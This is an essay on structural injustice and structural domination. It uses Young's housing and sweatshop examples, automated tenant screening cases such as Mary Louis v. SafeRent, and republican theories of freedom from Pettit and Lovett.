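# Structural injustice and structural domination in automated markets and institutions

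## The question and the basic terms

Structural injustice is a term in political philosophy for a wrong that lies in how a society is arranged. Ordinary social processes expose some groups to domination or deprivation while giving others power or opportunity, and this can happen even when nearly everyone follows the accepted rules. The idea owes most to Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist who died in 2006. Structural domination, a more contested term, is a lack of freedom that depends on social positions and rules and cannot be fully explained by one agent's power over another. It grew out of arguments among republicans, here meaning political theorists who define freedom as having no master. Scholars now apply both ideas to software that scores applicants, assigns work or recommends prices, and to the fear that people in general will lose influence to AI.

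### Sandy's search for a flat

Much of the debate goes back to an invented case that Young presented in a lecture at the University of Kansas, published as *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), and again in *Responsibility for Justice*, the book she left unfinished. Risse (2011) notes in his review of the book that housing is her recurring example.

Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She lives in a run-down building in the central city and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. A developer buys the building to turn it into flats for sale. The owner did not have to sell, but Himmelreich and Lim's *AI and Structural Injustice* adds, from a later version of the story, that he may have lacked the money to keep the building in proper repair. Neither law nor custom required him to find his tenants another home. The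 developer and the investors also had a choice, and it was an easy one because well-paid young professionals wanted to move back into the centre.

At first Sandy does not mind leaving, because she thinks the rent is too high and sees a chance to live closer to her job. An agent at a flat-finding service goes out of his way to help her, but he can only show her what is available. Most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few flats are very expensive. Planners and land-use regulators helped shape that supply, partly through decisions they made long before Sandy began looking. Most of the suburban flats she can afford are on the other side of the city, and in the city itself she finds few that are affordable, decent and safe for her children. So she decides to buy a car with some of the money she had meant for rent. She also applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the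 wait is about two years.

After two months of searching, and close to her eviction date, Sandy settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work when traffic is light. The children will share the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed in the living room. But the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which she can't pay because she spent her savings on the down payment for the car, so she and her children now face homelessness. The landlord could waive the deposit, but it is typical of the market, and without it he would presumably take on a risk that his competitors do not.

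The most telling step is Sandy's purchase of a car. She had a good reason to buy it, since the bus journey to work from the flats she could afford would have been long and tiring, but it used up the money that would have secured the flat. She and everyone she dealt with had real choices throughout, yet each choice she made left her fewer options for the next, which no one had intended.

### The same search with software

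Suppose now that software recommends the rents and screens the applicants. This is common in the United States. Shelterforce (2025), a housing magazine, reported that most landlords use some form of screening technology, possibly as many as 90 percent. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, describes how these tools work in *Rental Housing* (2025). A screening tool gathers an applicant's credit and criminal history, employment, income, and record of rent payments or evictions. Some tools use machine learning to predict from past patterns how reliable the applicant will be. The landlord receives a report, often with a score or a recommendation, and decides whether to let the flat.

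This happened to a real applicant, Mary Louis, in Massachusetts in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy towards the rent, but the management company refused her because of a score. Bedayn reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (2024) that she sent in references showing she had paid her rent on time or early for sixteen years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". SafeRent Solutions, which produced the score, argued in court that it should not be liable for discrimination because it left the final decision to landlords. The judge let the discrimination claims go ahead, and the firm settled in 2024 for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault.

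So the software split the decision between two organisations, and each could say the other was responsible. Sandy could at least have asked her last landlord to make an exception. Louis did ask, but nobody would accept that they had the authority to reverse the refusal. The management company's answer is questionable, though, because the company chose to buy the score and its managers could change the rule against appeals.

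Software also makes a refusal harder to understand and correct. Advocacy groups told GAO that a tool may give the landlord a recommendation without the data behind it or the weight each item carried, so neither landlord nor applicant can spot a mistake. Of roughly 26,700 complaints about screening that a federal consumer agency received between January 2019 and September 2022, about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. Complaints do not give an error rate, since people with accurate reports have less reason to write in. Even an accurate record can mislead. In Washington, D.C., only 5.5 percent of eviction filings in 2018 ended in a formal eviction, according to Shelterforce, yet a filing alone can count against a tenant for years. A careless landlord did harm only in his own buildings, but a bad entry in a shared database can follow an applicant across a city, even to buildings that use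 different software. In October 2026, the CalMatters guest commentary *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* complained that automated systems leave rejected families with little recourse.

Much of Sandy's story stays the same. The mall and the bus routes have not moved, the wait for a subsidy is still two years, and she still lacks three months' rent. Screening mainly affects who gets a flat. If there are ten decent flats for fifteen families, even a perfectly accurate and unbiased score will leave five families without one. Rent-setting software, by contrast, can affect how much housing people can get, because owners who follow its recommendations may raise rents and accept more empty units.

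One therefore cannot judge the software from its code alone. Scholars use the term socio-technical system for software together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives through which it has its effects. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) analyses another screening product, CoreLogic's CrimSAFE, in this way. A 2018 lawsuit alleged that CrimSAFE rejected applicants over past arrests, even where the charges had been withdrawn, and that this particularly disadvantaged people of colour. The paper examines the purpose of the score, the records that feed it, the landlords who may rely on it too heavily, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. On this approach, the same code is part of a different system when a landlord treats its score as final than when he considers the score alongside references.

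### Structure, position and power

A social structure consists of the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that determine which options people in different positions have. Sandy's includes the law of leases, the customary deposit, her savings, the developer's capital, and the houses built where flats could have been. A structure lasts because people keep acting within it, so Young warned against picturing it as something separate from people that constrains them from outside. Sandy herself helps, in a small way, to maintain the pattern that shuts her out. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because others regard them as more comfortable, and when many people act on that view, the suburbs gain better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money.

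A position is a place in this web of relations, such as tenant, owner or head of a zoning board. It is distinct from the person who holds it. A kinder owner would have faced the same repair bills, and a thriftier tenant on Sandy's wage the same rents.

Power here means the ability to control what other people do or the conditions in which they do it. Someone interferes with another person when he uses that ability to block or worsen her choice, as a landlord does when he turns down her application. People are dominated when they are subject to power they do not control, whether or not anyone uses it. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) also gives, is a slaveholder who leaves the people he enslaves alone but still has them at his mercy. A milder example is a landlord who may end a tenancy at a month's notice for any reason but never does.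 His tenant has lost nothing so far, but she has reason to keep him happy.

Storms and diseases dominate people only in a metaphorical sense, because complaining of domination means complaining about other people. A housing market is harder to classify because people made it and could make it differently, but it has no will of its own and nobody directs the whole of it. Theorists of structural domination and their critics disagree mainly about whether such an arrangement can itself dominate people, or whether only persons and organised groups can.

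### Misfortune, individual wrong and structural wrong

Young argued that what happens to Sandy is a structural wrong, meaning one that arises from the way accepted rules and many people's ordinary actions combine. If lightning had destroyed her building, she would have suffered a misfortune, but bad luck does not explain a shortage of decent, affordable housing, which is predictable in a prosperous city without large-scale non-profit building. If a landlord had turned her away because of her race, he would have committed an individual wrong, and she would know whom to sue. The shortage instead comes about through the normal conduct of renters, buyers, lenders, brokers, developers and planners, most of whom do not intend it.

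Young's argument has a gap. She acknowledged that some readers might contest the claim of injustice, and said she would assume it for the rest of the lecture. Jonathan Wolff, in the opening chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), says a full argument would have to establish that a social structure exists, that it has led to harm, and that the harm is an injustice. The third claim does not follow from the first two. When millions of shoppers start to buy online, many shopkeepers lose trade through no fault of their own, but it is far from obvious that anyone has treated them unjustly. Wolff suggests some marks of injustice. The harm may fall on people who are already disadvantaged, or it may upset plans they had good reason to think would succeed, as when a family moves to be near a bus line and the city then cuts the service. Some theorists would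 add that others must gain from the arrangement without warrant. Sandy's case clearly has the first mark, since she is poorly paid and has little to fall back on, but it is debatable whether it has the others.

Another objection concerns the claim that nobody in particular is at fault. Virginia Mantouvalou, a professor of human rights and labour law at University College London, points out in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, that Young says hardly anything about the law in Sandy's city. Some statute or rule allowed the eviction of a mother with two children, and some welfare scheme failed to help her. If everyone in the story obeyed the law, that may be a reason to ask whether the lawmakers were at fault. The objection has force, because the two-year wait for a subsidy looks much more like the result of a public decision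 than of market forces. It does not rule out a structural description, since Mantouvalou herself accepts that changing the law would not cure every such injustice. But it does mean that even if no one broke the rules, someone may still be to blame.

### Blame for the past and duty for the future

The philosopher David Estlund (2020) calls the underlying difficulty the culprit problem: "How can something be wrong without any culprits?" Young answered partly by separating two meanings of "responsibility". The first is blame, which requires tracing a past harm to what someone did and checking that he acted voluntarily and knew enough about what he was doing. Courts largely work this way, and finding one party guilty usually clears the others. The second is a forward-looking duty, which falls on people because they take part in a process with unjust results and could help to change it, whether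 or not they did anything blameworthy. Young wanted both. She thought that banks which refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods, and landlords who neglect their buildings, deserve blame and punishment. Her only objection was that such findings of blame, however many, would not explain why a whole city is short of affordable homes.

The Louis settlement shows how the two can mix. SafeRent paid for what the plaintiffs said it had done, and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers and to have any new score validated by an outside party the plaintiffs accept. These terms bind only SafeRent and don't require anyone to build housing. Louis ended up in a place that cost $200 more, in a less desirable area.

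These cases raise two questions. The first is whether a person in the position of Sandy or Louis suffers a wrong or a loss of freedom, or is only unlucky. The second is who owes what to whom if the person has been wronged. People who agree that Sandy suffers an injustice might still disagree about the second question. Some might think that only the legislature owes her anything, and others that the developer and the buyers of the new condominiums do too. Young went further and held that people in Sandy's own position share the duty to change the housing system, because they have the most at stake in it and often know best how it works.

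## Young on structural injustice and shared responsibility, 1990 to 2011

### Domination without a dominator

Long before she wrote about the housing case, Young developed the ideas behind it in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She criticized philosophers there for treating justice mostly as a question of distribution, meaning who should have how much income, property or opportunity. In the chapter *Five Faces of Oppression*, she wrote that justice also concerns the institutions people need to develop and use their abilities and to cooperate with one another. On this view, injustice takes two main forms, oppression and domination, and she called both "disabling constraints".

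Young defined oppression as what keeps people from developing and using their abilities. Its five faces are exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, violence and cultural imperialism, where one group's outlook is treated as everyone's. Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) points out that she did not limit the term to dictatorships.

Young defined domination as institutional conditions that keep people from taking part in deciding what they do or the conditions in which they do it. Domination often accompanies oppression but can occur without it. An engineer whose employer sets her projects, hours and place of work without consulting her is dominated under this definition, even if she is well paid and has every chance to use her talents.

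Young's definition of domination does not require a dominator. It can be applied by asking what say people have in the arrangements they live under, without finding anyone who controls those arrangements. But she added that people live under domination when others can determine the conditions of their action, directly or through the structural effects of what those others do, without being subject to any influence in return. Structural effects cover a great deal. Well-off buyers who move into a city centre, for example, help to set the terms on which poorer tenants can live there, although no buyer has power over any particular tenant. This breadth is also a weakness. Hardly anyone has a say in the price of bread, so the definition needs some limit to distinguish injustice from ordinary life in a large society.

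### The definition of structural injustice

*Responsibility for Justice* came out in 2011, five years after Young's death. Her husband wrote in its preface that, apart from minor changes, the text was as she had left it on her computer in 2005. Risse doubts this, because the first chapter mentions the financial collapse of 2008. It is therefore risky to rely heavily on any single phrase in the book, but its definition of structural injustice is close to one Young published herself in the essay *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005).

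In the book's version, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities, while enabling others to dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities to develop and exercise theirs.

The definition requires the cause to be a social process, which rules out a lightning strike or one landlord's malice. The threat must face a large group, so one family's bad luck does not count. People can be under systematic threat before any harm occurs. For example, a tenant who has always paid her rent but would lose her home after a month's illness already belongs to the group. The threat can be of either domination or deprivation, which correspond roughly to the two forms of injustice from 1990.

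The clause about other people's gains rules out misfortunes that leave everyone worse off, such as a slump that ruins landlords and tenants alike. But it is loosely worded. Young required only that the same processes help other people, not that those people gain because the victims lose or gain more than they should. The clause therefore describes an unequal pattern without showing that it is unjust. Young partly dealt with this problem in the 2005 essay. She wrote that all social structures constrain and enable people, so constraint alone is no injustice, and that injustice depends on whether the rules and practices amount to "fair terms of cooperation", a phrase she took from the philosopher John Rawls. This is a better answer than her Kansas lecture gave, but it rests on a standard of fairness that she did not spell out.

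Young also changed her description of the fortunate, from having "access to an abundance of resources" in 2005 to having opportunities to develop their capacities in the book. The change fits her earlier complaint about distribution, since good schools and interesting work are advantages but not forms of wealth. The phrase about enabling others to dominate, which is in both versions, raises a harder problem. It suggests that people dominate and structures put them in a position to do so. This claim is weaker than the 1990 definition, in which institutional conditions were enough for domination.

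### The clothing trade as a structure

Young's main example outside housing was the global clothing trade. From the 1990s, an anti-sweatshop movement, strong on North American campuses, handed out leaflets outside shops such as Gap, Nike and Disney, telling shoppers that they shared responsibility for conditions in distant factories. Many shoppers found this absurd and blamed the factory owners, yet the campaign won sympathy, and Young wanted to know why.

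Most of the workers Young described in 2005 were female and often as young as 13 or 14. In peak seasons they worked ten to sixteen hours a day, with few breaks and no sick leave, frequently for less than the legal minimum wage. Employers threatened, fired or blacklisted those who tried to organise, and some organisers were beaten or killed. Their wages generally came to a small part of the retail price, often under 6 percent.

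A long chain of firms stood between the worker and the shopper. Young took one example from the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman, in which the American retailer J.C. Penney bought from an importer, which passed its specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a local contractor, which divided the work among several factories, and these also gave out sewing to people at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Firms higher up such a chain often had no legal responsibility for what the firms below them did.

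Young drew her account of structure from several theorists, and each part of it fits this trade. A structure is an objective constraint to the people inside it. Jean-Paul Sartre used the term "practico-inert" for conditions that past actions have left in the physical world, and Young gave the example of motorways and rail lines that planners laid down decades ago. Similarly, a seamstress cannot change the location of the factory or the lack of other work nearby, although both result from people's past actions. A constraint may also be an incentive that makes one choice cheap and another ruinous, rather than a rule with a penalty.

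How tightly people are constrained depends on their position, an idea Young took from the sociologist Peter Blau. Positions in the garment trade include seamstress, subcontractor, exporter, brand executive and shopper. A small subcontractor has power over his workers but may be close to insolvency, while the big brands usually make large profits.

Young took the idea from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens that people maintain a structure by acting within it. For example, a buyer who places a rush order for the autumn collection relies on the custom that shops change their stock every season, and gives everyone else a reason to expect the custom to continue next year.

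The combined result may be one that nobody wanted, which Sartre called a "counter-finality". For example, several poor countries needed jobs and foreign currency, so they set up export zones with lower taxes and looser regulation to attract factories. Each country's decision put pressure on its neighbours to offer the same. Labour standards can fall in all of these countries without any of them gaining a lasting advantage.

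The example fits Young's account less well towards the top of the supply chain. A subcontractor may have no room to raise wages, but a retailer that sets the price and the delivery date chooses some of the conditions that the subcontractor has to accept. Once campaigners have published the results, they are hard to describe as unintended.

### Liability and social connection

Young used the term "liability model" for responsibility understood as blame for a past harm. The party at fault may be a company, if it acts as a unit. She also included strict liability in this model, under which an owner must pay for damage that he did not intend and could not have controlled.

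This model suits much of what happens in the clothing trade. Young thought that courts should punish owners who break labour law and that governments deserve blame when they fail to enforce it. But some owners can reply that competitors would undercut them if they paid more, and some governments can reply that they lack the money and staff for inspections. Shutting a factory down may not help either, because two more are likely to open elsewhere.

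Young therefore added the social connection model, in which the forward-looking duty falls on all agents whose actions contribute to the processes that produce injustice. She set it between two familiar views. Some philosophers hold that duties of justice exist only among fellow citizens, which she thought arbitrary, since people depend on others far outside their borders. Others hold that everyone has the same duty to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, which she thought demanded too much and left out the relations between people. Her view owed much to Onora O'Neill, who argued that people who buy a shirt count on strangers to have made it, and thereby take on obligations to them.

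In 2005 Young listed five features that set the model apart from liability:

1. It does not isolate the guilty. If a manager hires thugs to beat workers, both he and they are guilty of a crime. Convicting them does not release the brands that sell the factory's goods, or the people who buy them, from responsibility for conditions across the trade.
2. It puts normal conditions up for judgement. A court treats a crime as a departure from an acceptable state of affairs, which it tries to restore. Young thought that some of what is normal in the clothing trade is unacceptable, such as unemployment so high that even the worst jobs attract several applicants.
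3. It looks forward more than back. A robbery is over, but a sweatshop will go on doing harm unless somebody intervenes. History still matters, because people need it to understand how the process works.
4. Responsibility is shared. Each participant is personally responsible, but only in part, and nobody can measure the part. Young took this from the philosopher Larry May, who contrasted it with the responsibility of a corporation, which may not fall on any individual member.
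5. People can discharge it only through collective action. A single shopper who boycotts a brand will not change conditions in its factories. She has to persuade others and organise with them, often by way of the state but not always.

In the Kansas lecture two years earlier, Young had listed discretion instead of collective action. People with a responsibility must bring about a certain outcome but can judge for themselves how to do it, whereas a duty in the strict sense specifies the actions they must perform. She continued to use this idea to answer the worry that her model is too demanding for people who take part in dozens of unjust processes at once.

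Young's contrast between responsibility and liability is probably too sharp. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, point out that finding one agent liable does not clear the others. If two people each light a fire big enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge and burn it down, the law holds both liable. Young had assumed that a person is liable only if the harm would have been smaller or would not have happened without her action. Neither arsonist passes that test, and lawyers gave it up as a general requirement for that reason. A retailer that demands faster delivery at ever lower cost may therefore be liable alongside the factory owner. Barry and Ferracioli also note that Young never explained what it takes to "contribute" to an injustice, although her own model depends on it.

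These points reduce the number of cases that only the social connection model can handle, but some remain. Their account extends liability to people who causally help to sustain unjust rules and could learn about reforms without great difficulty. That includes many shoppers, but it gives them little guidance on what to do next, especially when no single reform is available and nothing will happen unless others join in.

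Young also argued on practical grounds that people who feel accused tend to defend themselves or blame someone else, and in cases of structural injustice there is nearly always someone else to blame. Barry and Ferracioli reply that blame has worked well for the anti-sweatshop movement. Campaigners singled out companies such as Nike, and customers who wore the shoes felt involved rather than excused. Neither side offers more than impressions, and they may both be right, because a campaign can blame a company and ask its customers for help without accusing those customers.

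### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

People can share responsibility without bearing it equally. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) summarizes a talk Young gave on the clothing trade in March 2004. It lists four grounds on which people can decide where to put their energy: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. The 2003 lecture had listed connection instead of collective ability. By 2004, connection had become the reason people had any responsibility at all, and the four grounds only helped determine how much responsibility they had and what kind.

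Power is the capacity to change the process. A large brand can alter its purchasing terms for thousands of suppliers, while a subcontractor can do little, so people with limited time should put pressure on the brand. But Young recognized that those with the most power often have the most to gain from leaving the process alone, so people with less power have a responsibility to push them to change it.

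Young held that privileged people, those who benefit from an unjust structure, have a special responsibility because they can adapt easily, not because they are to blame. Middle-class shoppers, for example, have little individual power over the clothing trade, but they enjoy cheap clothes and could pay somewhat more without serious hardship. The argument does not apply in the same way to a poor shopper who buys the same clothes because she can't afford more expensive ones.

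Young used "interest" to mean a stake in changing the structure. Garment workers have such a stake, so they share the responsibility, as tenants like Sandy do in housing. This was her most controversial ground for assigning responsibility. She supported it with research that found factory inspections organised by employers were often ineffective or even harmful when workers had no real involvement. She also thought that treating people only as victims was paternalistic. But workers can lose their jobs or be killed for organising, and Young accepted that where they have no freedom to organise, they can meet their responsibility only with outside support. This condition keeps the greatest demands from falling on the people least able to act, and means that workers' interest mainly gives them a claim to lead.

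People have collective ability when they can draw on an existing group. A student with no money or influence may belong to a university that sells clothing under its own name, and a union member has an organisation with experience of running campaigns. City governments buy in bulk, and in April 2003 Milwaukee's Common Council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met several labour-rights conditions.

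Young did not say how to weigh the four grounds against each other, and they can support different conclusions. The owner of a small factory has some power over his workers but little privilege, and he has an interest in keeping costs down. She did suggest that widespread and lasting violations of basic rights should come before lesser injustices. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends the lack of a formula, arguing that political responsibility calls for practical judgement. He says a consumer who has little power alone but belongs to a union can conclude that she should act through the union and follow the garment workers' lead. This advice is useful to someone who already wants to help, but much less useful for deciding whether someone else has done enough.

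### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a deeper problem in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*. Suppose a shopper has a responsibility to do something about sweatshops this year and does nothing. Guljar quotes Nussbaum's conclusion that "when the relevant time passes, she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". Young did not want to say this, because guilt belongs to the liability model. But if the shopper is not guilty, she starts the next year in the same position as a neighbour who worked hard against sweatshops. Both have a responsibility for the coming year and neither is to blame for the last one. This repeats every year, so nobody can ever be blamed for failing to act.

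Barry and Ferracioli ask how Young would judge today's executives and consumers twenty years from now, after many more workers have suffered. If she would not hold their inaction against them, they have less reason to act now. If she would, her view comes much closer to the liability model. They also raise a problem of fairness. One country may be unable to help because it has wasted its money on the military and mismanaged its economy, while another has managed well and already treats workers generously. If more capacity means more responsibility, the second country has to make up for the first one's waste.

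According to Risse, Young answered that people may choose how to meet their responsibility, but others may criticise them for doing too little, or for doing something ineffective or counterproductive. This is a sensible way to treat a shopper who joined the wrong campaign, but it is less convincing for a company that knew about the abuses, could have acted and chose not to. Such a company acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, the conditions under which Young herself allowed blame.

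Guljar offers three further replies. He says that guilt and shame often make people withdraw, so a forward-looking appeal may move them more, that publicity and political pressure can hold powerful agents to account whether or not they feel guilty, and that unions and other organisations can deal with those who would leave the work to others. The evidence for the first reply is weaker than he suggests, because June Tangney and Ronda Dearing, whose work he cites, connect withdrawal mainly with shame and find guilt more constructive. The other two are plausible accounts of how to get people to act, but they don't answer Nussbaum's question of whether a person who failed to act did wrong. Pressure on a company also needs a justification, and the natural one is that the company failed to do something it ought to have done.

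Young would do better to concede the point and say that people are not to blame merely for taking part in an unjust process, but can be to blame for neglecting the responsibility that comes with taking part. Her own comparison of political responsibility to a teacher's responsibility supports this. A new teacher is not at fault if her pupils cannot read, but she is at fault if she makes no effort to teach them. Russell (2026) defended a similar view in a conference talk, arguing that citizens and institutions, above all states, have "duties of superintendence" over social life. On this account, failing in these duties can justify blame even when no individual is culpable for directly causing the unjust outcome.

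Under this concession, responsibility still comes from participation rather than fault, as Young held. The concession also addresses the case of the wasteful country, because the country's past neglect can now add to what it owes. But Young could no longer promise that nobody need feel accused, and she would lose part of her defence against the charge that she asks too much.

Young would also have to admit that some collective failures can be traced to particular people's decisions at a particular time. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model plays down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. Voters in an election choose between known candidates on a known day, whereas a housing shortage builds up slowly. But blaming the whole people would overlook the many who voted against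 Bush.

Neglect will be hard to prove in most structural cases. A shopper can often say that she gave her time to another cause or found nobody to join her, and either may be a good answer given the discretion Young allowed. A retailer that has read reports about its own suppliers for ten years and kept asking them for lower prices cannot defend itself in this way.

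## Why the republican theory of freedom required a dominator, 1996 to 2012

While Young was describing wrongs that nobody in particular commits, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit was developing a theory of freedom in which people are unfree only if someone dominates them. Pettit traces the theory to work on criminal justice with John Braithwaite in 1990. He recast it as "anti-power" in 1996 and called it freedom as non-domination in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. The American political theorist Frank Lovett built a closely related account in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). Both hold that people are unfree when another agent has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their choices, even if that agent never uses it. Young's 1990 definition had allowed institutional conditions alone to dominate people, but Pettit and Lovett require an agent who dominates.

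### The kindly slaveholder

Suppose a slaveholder is fond of a man he owns and lets him live as he pleases. The man chooses his own work, goes where he likes and says what he thinks. If freedom means that nobody interferes, as liberals who follow Isaiah Berlin hold, he is free for as long as this lasts.

Pettit disagrees. The man does what he wants only because his owner lets him, and the owner could change his mind after a quarrel or a bad harvest. So the man has good reason to watch his owner's moods and flatter him, and a free person does not have to live like that. A cruel owner would make his life worse, but Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, insist that the kind one dominates him in the same sense.

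Republican theorists define A as free in a choice when no B can interfere in it at will and without control. B may be a person or a suitably organised group. B interferes by removing one of A's options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. B's ability to interfere is uncontrolled when nothing outside his own will would reliably stop him. His kindness therefore does not count as control. Nor does his conscience, because someone who thinks interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness or malice. Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that this requirement matters a great deal to the theory, because if an owner's good character were enough, his slave would count as free.

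Almost everyone has some power to annoy almost everyone else, so Pettit confines the serious complaint to the basic liberties, such as speech, association and the choice of where to live or work. Even these need only enough protection for people to look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. He calls this the eyeball test. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets her speak freely at election time. She fails the test because she can speak freely only if he allows it.

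### Law that people control

The state can fine, tax and imprison people. Pettit relies on it to protect weaker people from private masters, so he has to explain why the state does not itself become a more powerful master.

His answer starts from an example. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When he asks for a drink that evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, because she is acting on terms that he set. She would dominate him if she kept the key out of spite, or because she had decided for herself that drink was bad for him.

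Law can resemble the friend with the key if citizens control it. In his 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, Pettit argued that a citizen has enough control when she has an equal share of influence over the government and the people are ready to resist a government that ignores them, through voting, protest, civil disobedience and, as a last resort, revolution. She can't demand more than an equal share, because she would then dominate her fellow citizens. A tax imposed under these conditions still interferes with her, but it doesn't dominate her.

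The comparison is imperfect, since the drinker decides the terms alone and a voter is one among millions. Simpson doubts that an equal but tiny share of influence gives anyone control. In the 2026 paper Pettit accepts that no citizen can turn the state's commands into commands she gives herself, and he sets a more modest standard. If the authorities decide to build a prison near her house, she can put it down to tough luck as long as the system, working properly, would have produced that decision even without any ill will towards her. A real democracy might meet this standard, at least for people who win some votes and lose others. A minority that loses every time has much better reason to suspect more than bad luck.

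### Why a structure cannot be a master

On this account, dominating someone means having her choices depend on one's will, so a dominator must have a will and be able to choose. The conference paper *Up Close and Personal* illustrates this with a person whom a kidnapper forces at gunpoint to act as a jailer. The jailer does not dominate the prisoner, since the kidnapper's will governs them both. Pettit also requires a dominator to know enough to be able to interfere. A company or a state can meet these conditions because it has procedures for forming judgements and acting on them, but the institution of slavery can't, because it has no beliefs and makes no decisions.

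Pettit and Lovett accept that slaveholders owed most of their power to laws, practices and customs that many other people kept going. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped to maintain slavery, and employers who would not hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. Pettit and Lovett even allow that such structures dominate "in a derived sense", meaning that they help agents to dominate. This facilitation view contrasts with that of structural critics such as Hasan, who holds in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* that the institution of slavery itself dominates the slave.

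If all the slaveholders on an island left, the people they had enslaved might go on suffering the effects of slavery, but they would no longer have a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Lovett's view that "to be dominated is to have a master", which implies that their domination would have ended. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, reports a related claim from Lovett's 2010 book. If the law abolished slavery but a former owner still had enough power to keep a former slave under her control, their relationship would be essentially the same as before. On this view, domination requires a master but can continue without the legal institution of slavery.

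This verdict on the island is easy to accept if the harm that remains is poverty or exhausted land, but harder to accept if the laws of slavery also remain in force, so that the next person to land there may claim the inhabitants as his property. Lovett would presumably say that the inhabitants, who have no master today, are at risk of domination but not yet dominated. That answer is consistent, but it does little to explain what is already wrong with their legal position.

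Pettit and Lovett disagree about what makes a power uncontrolled. As Blunt explains, Pettit and most republicans ask whether something compels the powerful to respect the interests of the people under them, while Lovett asks whether impartial rules constrain the powerful from outside. On Lovett's account, a landlord who had to follow a strict public code in choosing tenants might not dominate them, even if the tenants had no part in writing the code. Pettit would ask who controlled the code. This difference matters a good deal where an institution applies fixed rules to people who have no say in them, but both accounts require a dominator.

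### Prices and markets

If a tenant's rent doubles because well-paid people want to live in her street, she may lose her home as surely as if her landlord had evicted her out of dislike. On Pettit's view, she has suffered a loss, but the people who bid up the rent have not dominated her.

His main reason is that buyers in a market are what Lovett and Pettit, borrowing a word from Hobbes, call a mere multitude. Their purchases together move prices, but no buyer can move them alone and the buyers have no joint purpose, so there is no will for the tenant to placate. If the same people organised a boycott of her shop, they would be acting together and the case would be different.

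Pettit also distinguishes obstacles that block a particular choice from those that reduce what people can do in general. A roadblock keeps drivers out of the city centre, whereas a fuel shortage keeps them from driving anywhere. He is mainly concerned with the first kind, and high prices usually resemble the second.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus had objected that if the mere potential to interfere is domination, republicans must condemn market competition. But *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) quotes Pettit's approving report of Adam Smith's belief that "the market could reduce dependency and domination". A worker who can easily find another job has less reason to fear her boss. Pettit suggested that a well-functioning labour market or a basic income could protect workers in this way. Lovett also discussed a basic income. According to a summary of his book by BIEN, a network that studies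 and promotes the policy, he defined a just society as one that minimises the total domination its members can expect to suffer.

These arguments are convincing for competitive markets, where no one decides the outcome, but not for powerful firms. Pettit himself says a corporation dominates a town if it can treat the town as it likes because its departure would seriously endanger the local economy. And although being able to leave any job easily weakens each employer's power over a worker, she may still be unable to live without a job.

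### The coalition problem

A few strong passengers on a bus could together overpower any other passenger. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then everyone on the bus seems to be dominated by the rest, as does everyone who lives among other people. The political theorist Keith Dowding named this the coalition problem in 2011. It is one version of the over-generalization problem, the objection that a definition of domination is so wide that everyone is always dominated, which would make domination of little use as a political complaint.

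Pettit and the philosopher Christian List replied in the same year that a collection of people is not yet an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their answer with a professor and a class. The students could stop the lecture if they all decided to. But members of a group agent share certain beliefs and intentions and have organised themselves to act on them. An ordinary class has not done this, even if every student dislikes the professor. It would have done so if the students had agreed to drive the professor off campus after one more surprise quiz.

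Simpson argued that this reply creates a worse difficulty. Pettit needs the people to hold the state in check, and the people are not a group agent either. They have no way to reconcile their conflicting views or appoint a spokesman, except through the state itself. Yet they must have the power to resist together, since no citizen can stage a revolution alone. Simpson therefore introduced teams, meaning people who can act together without being organised as a group agent. For example, holidaymakers on a beach can save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. They have this power before any of them has linked arms, although none of them could save him alone.

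Simpson then imagined three masters and one slave, whom any two of the masters could overpower together. In the first version, one master wants to attack and the other two refuse. Both of the others plainly dominate the slave, because the attack would go ahead if either changed her mind. In the second version, all three are benevolent. Two of them would now have to change their minds to hurt the slave, but he still has reason to stay in their favour. Simpson concluded that the slave is still unfree, since Pettit had said that nobody can become free through the good will of the powerful.

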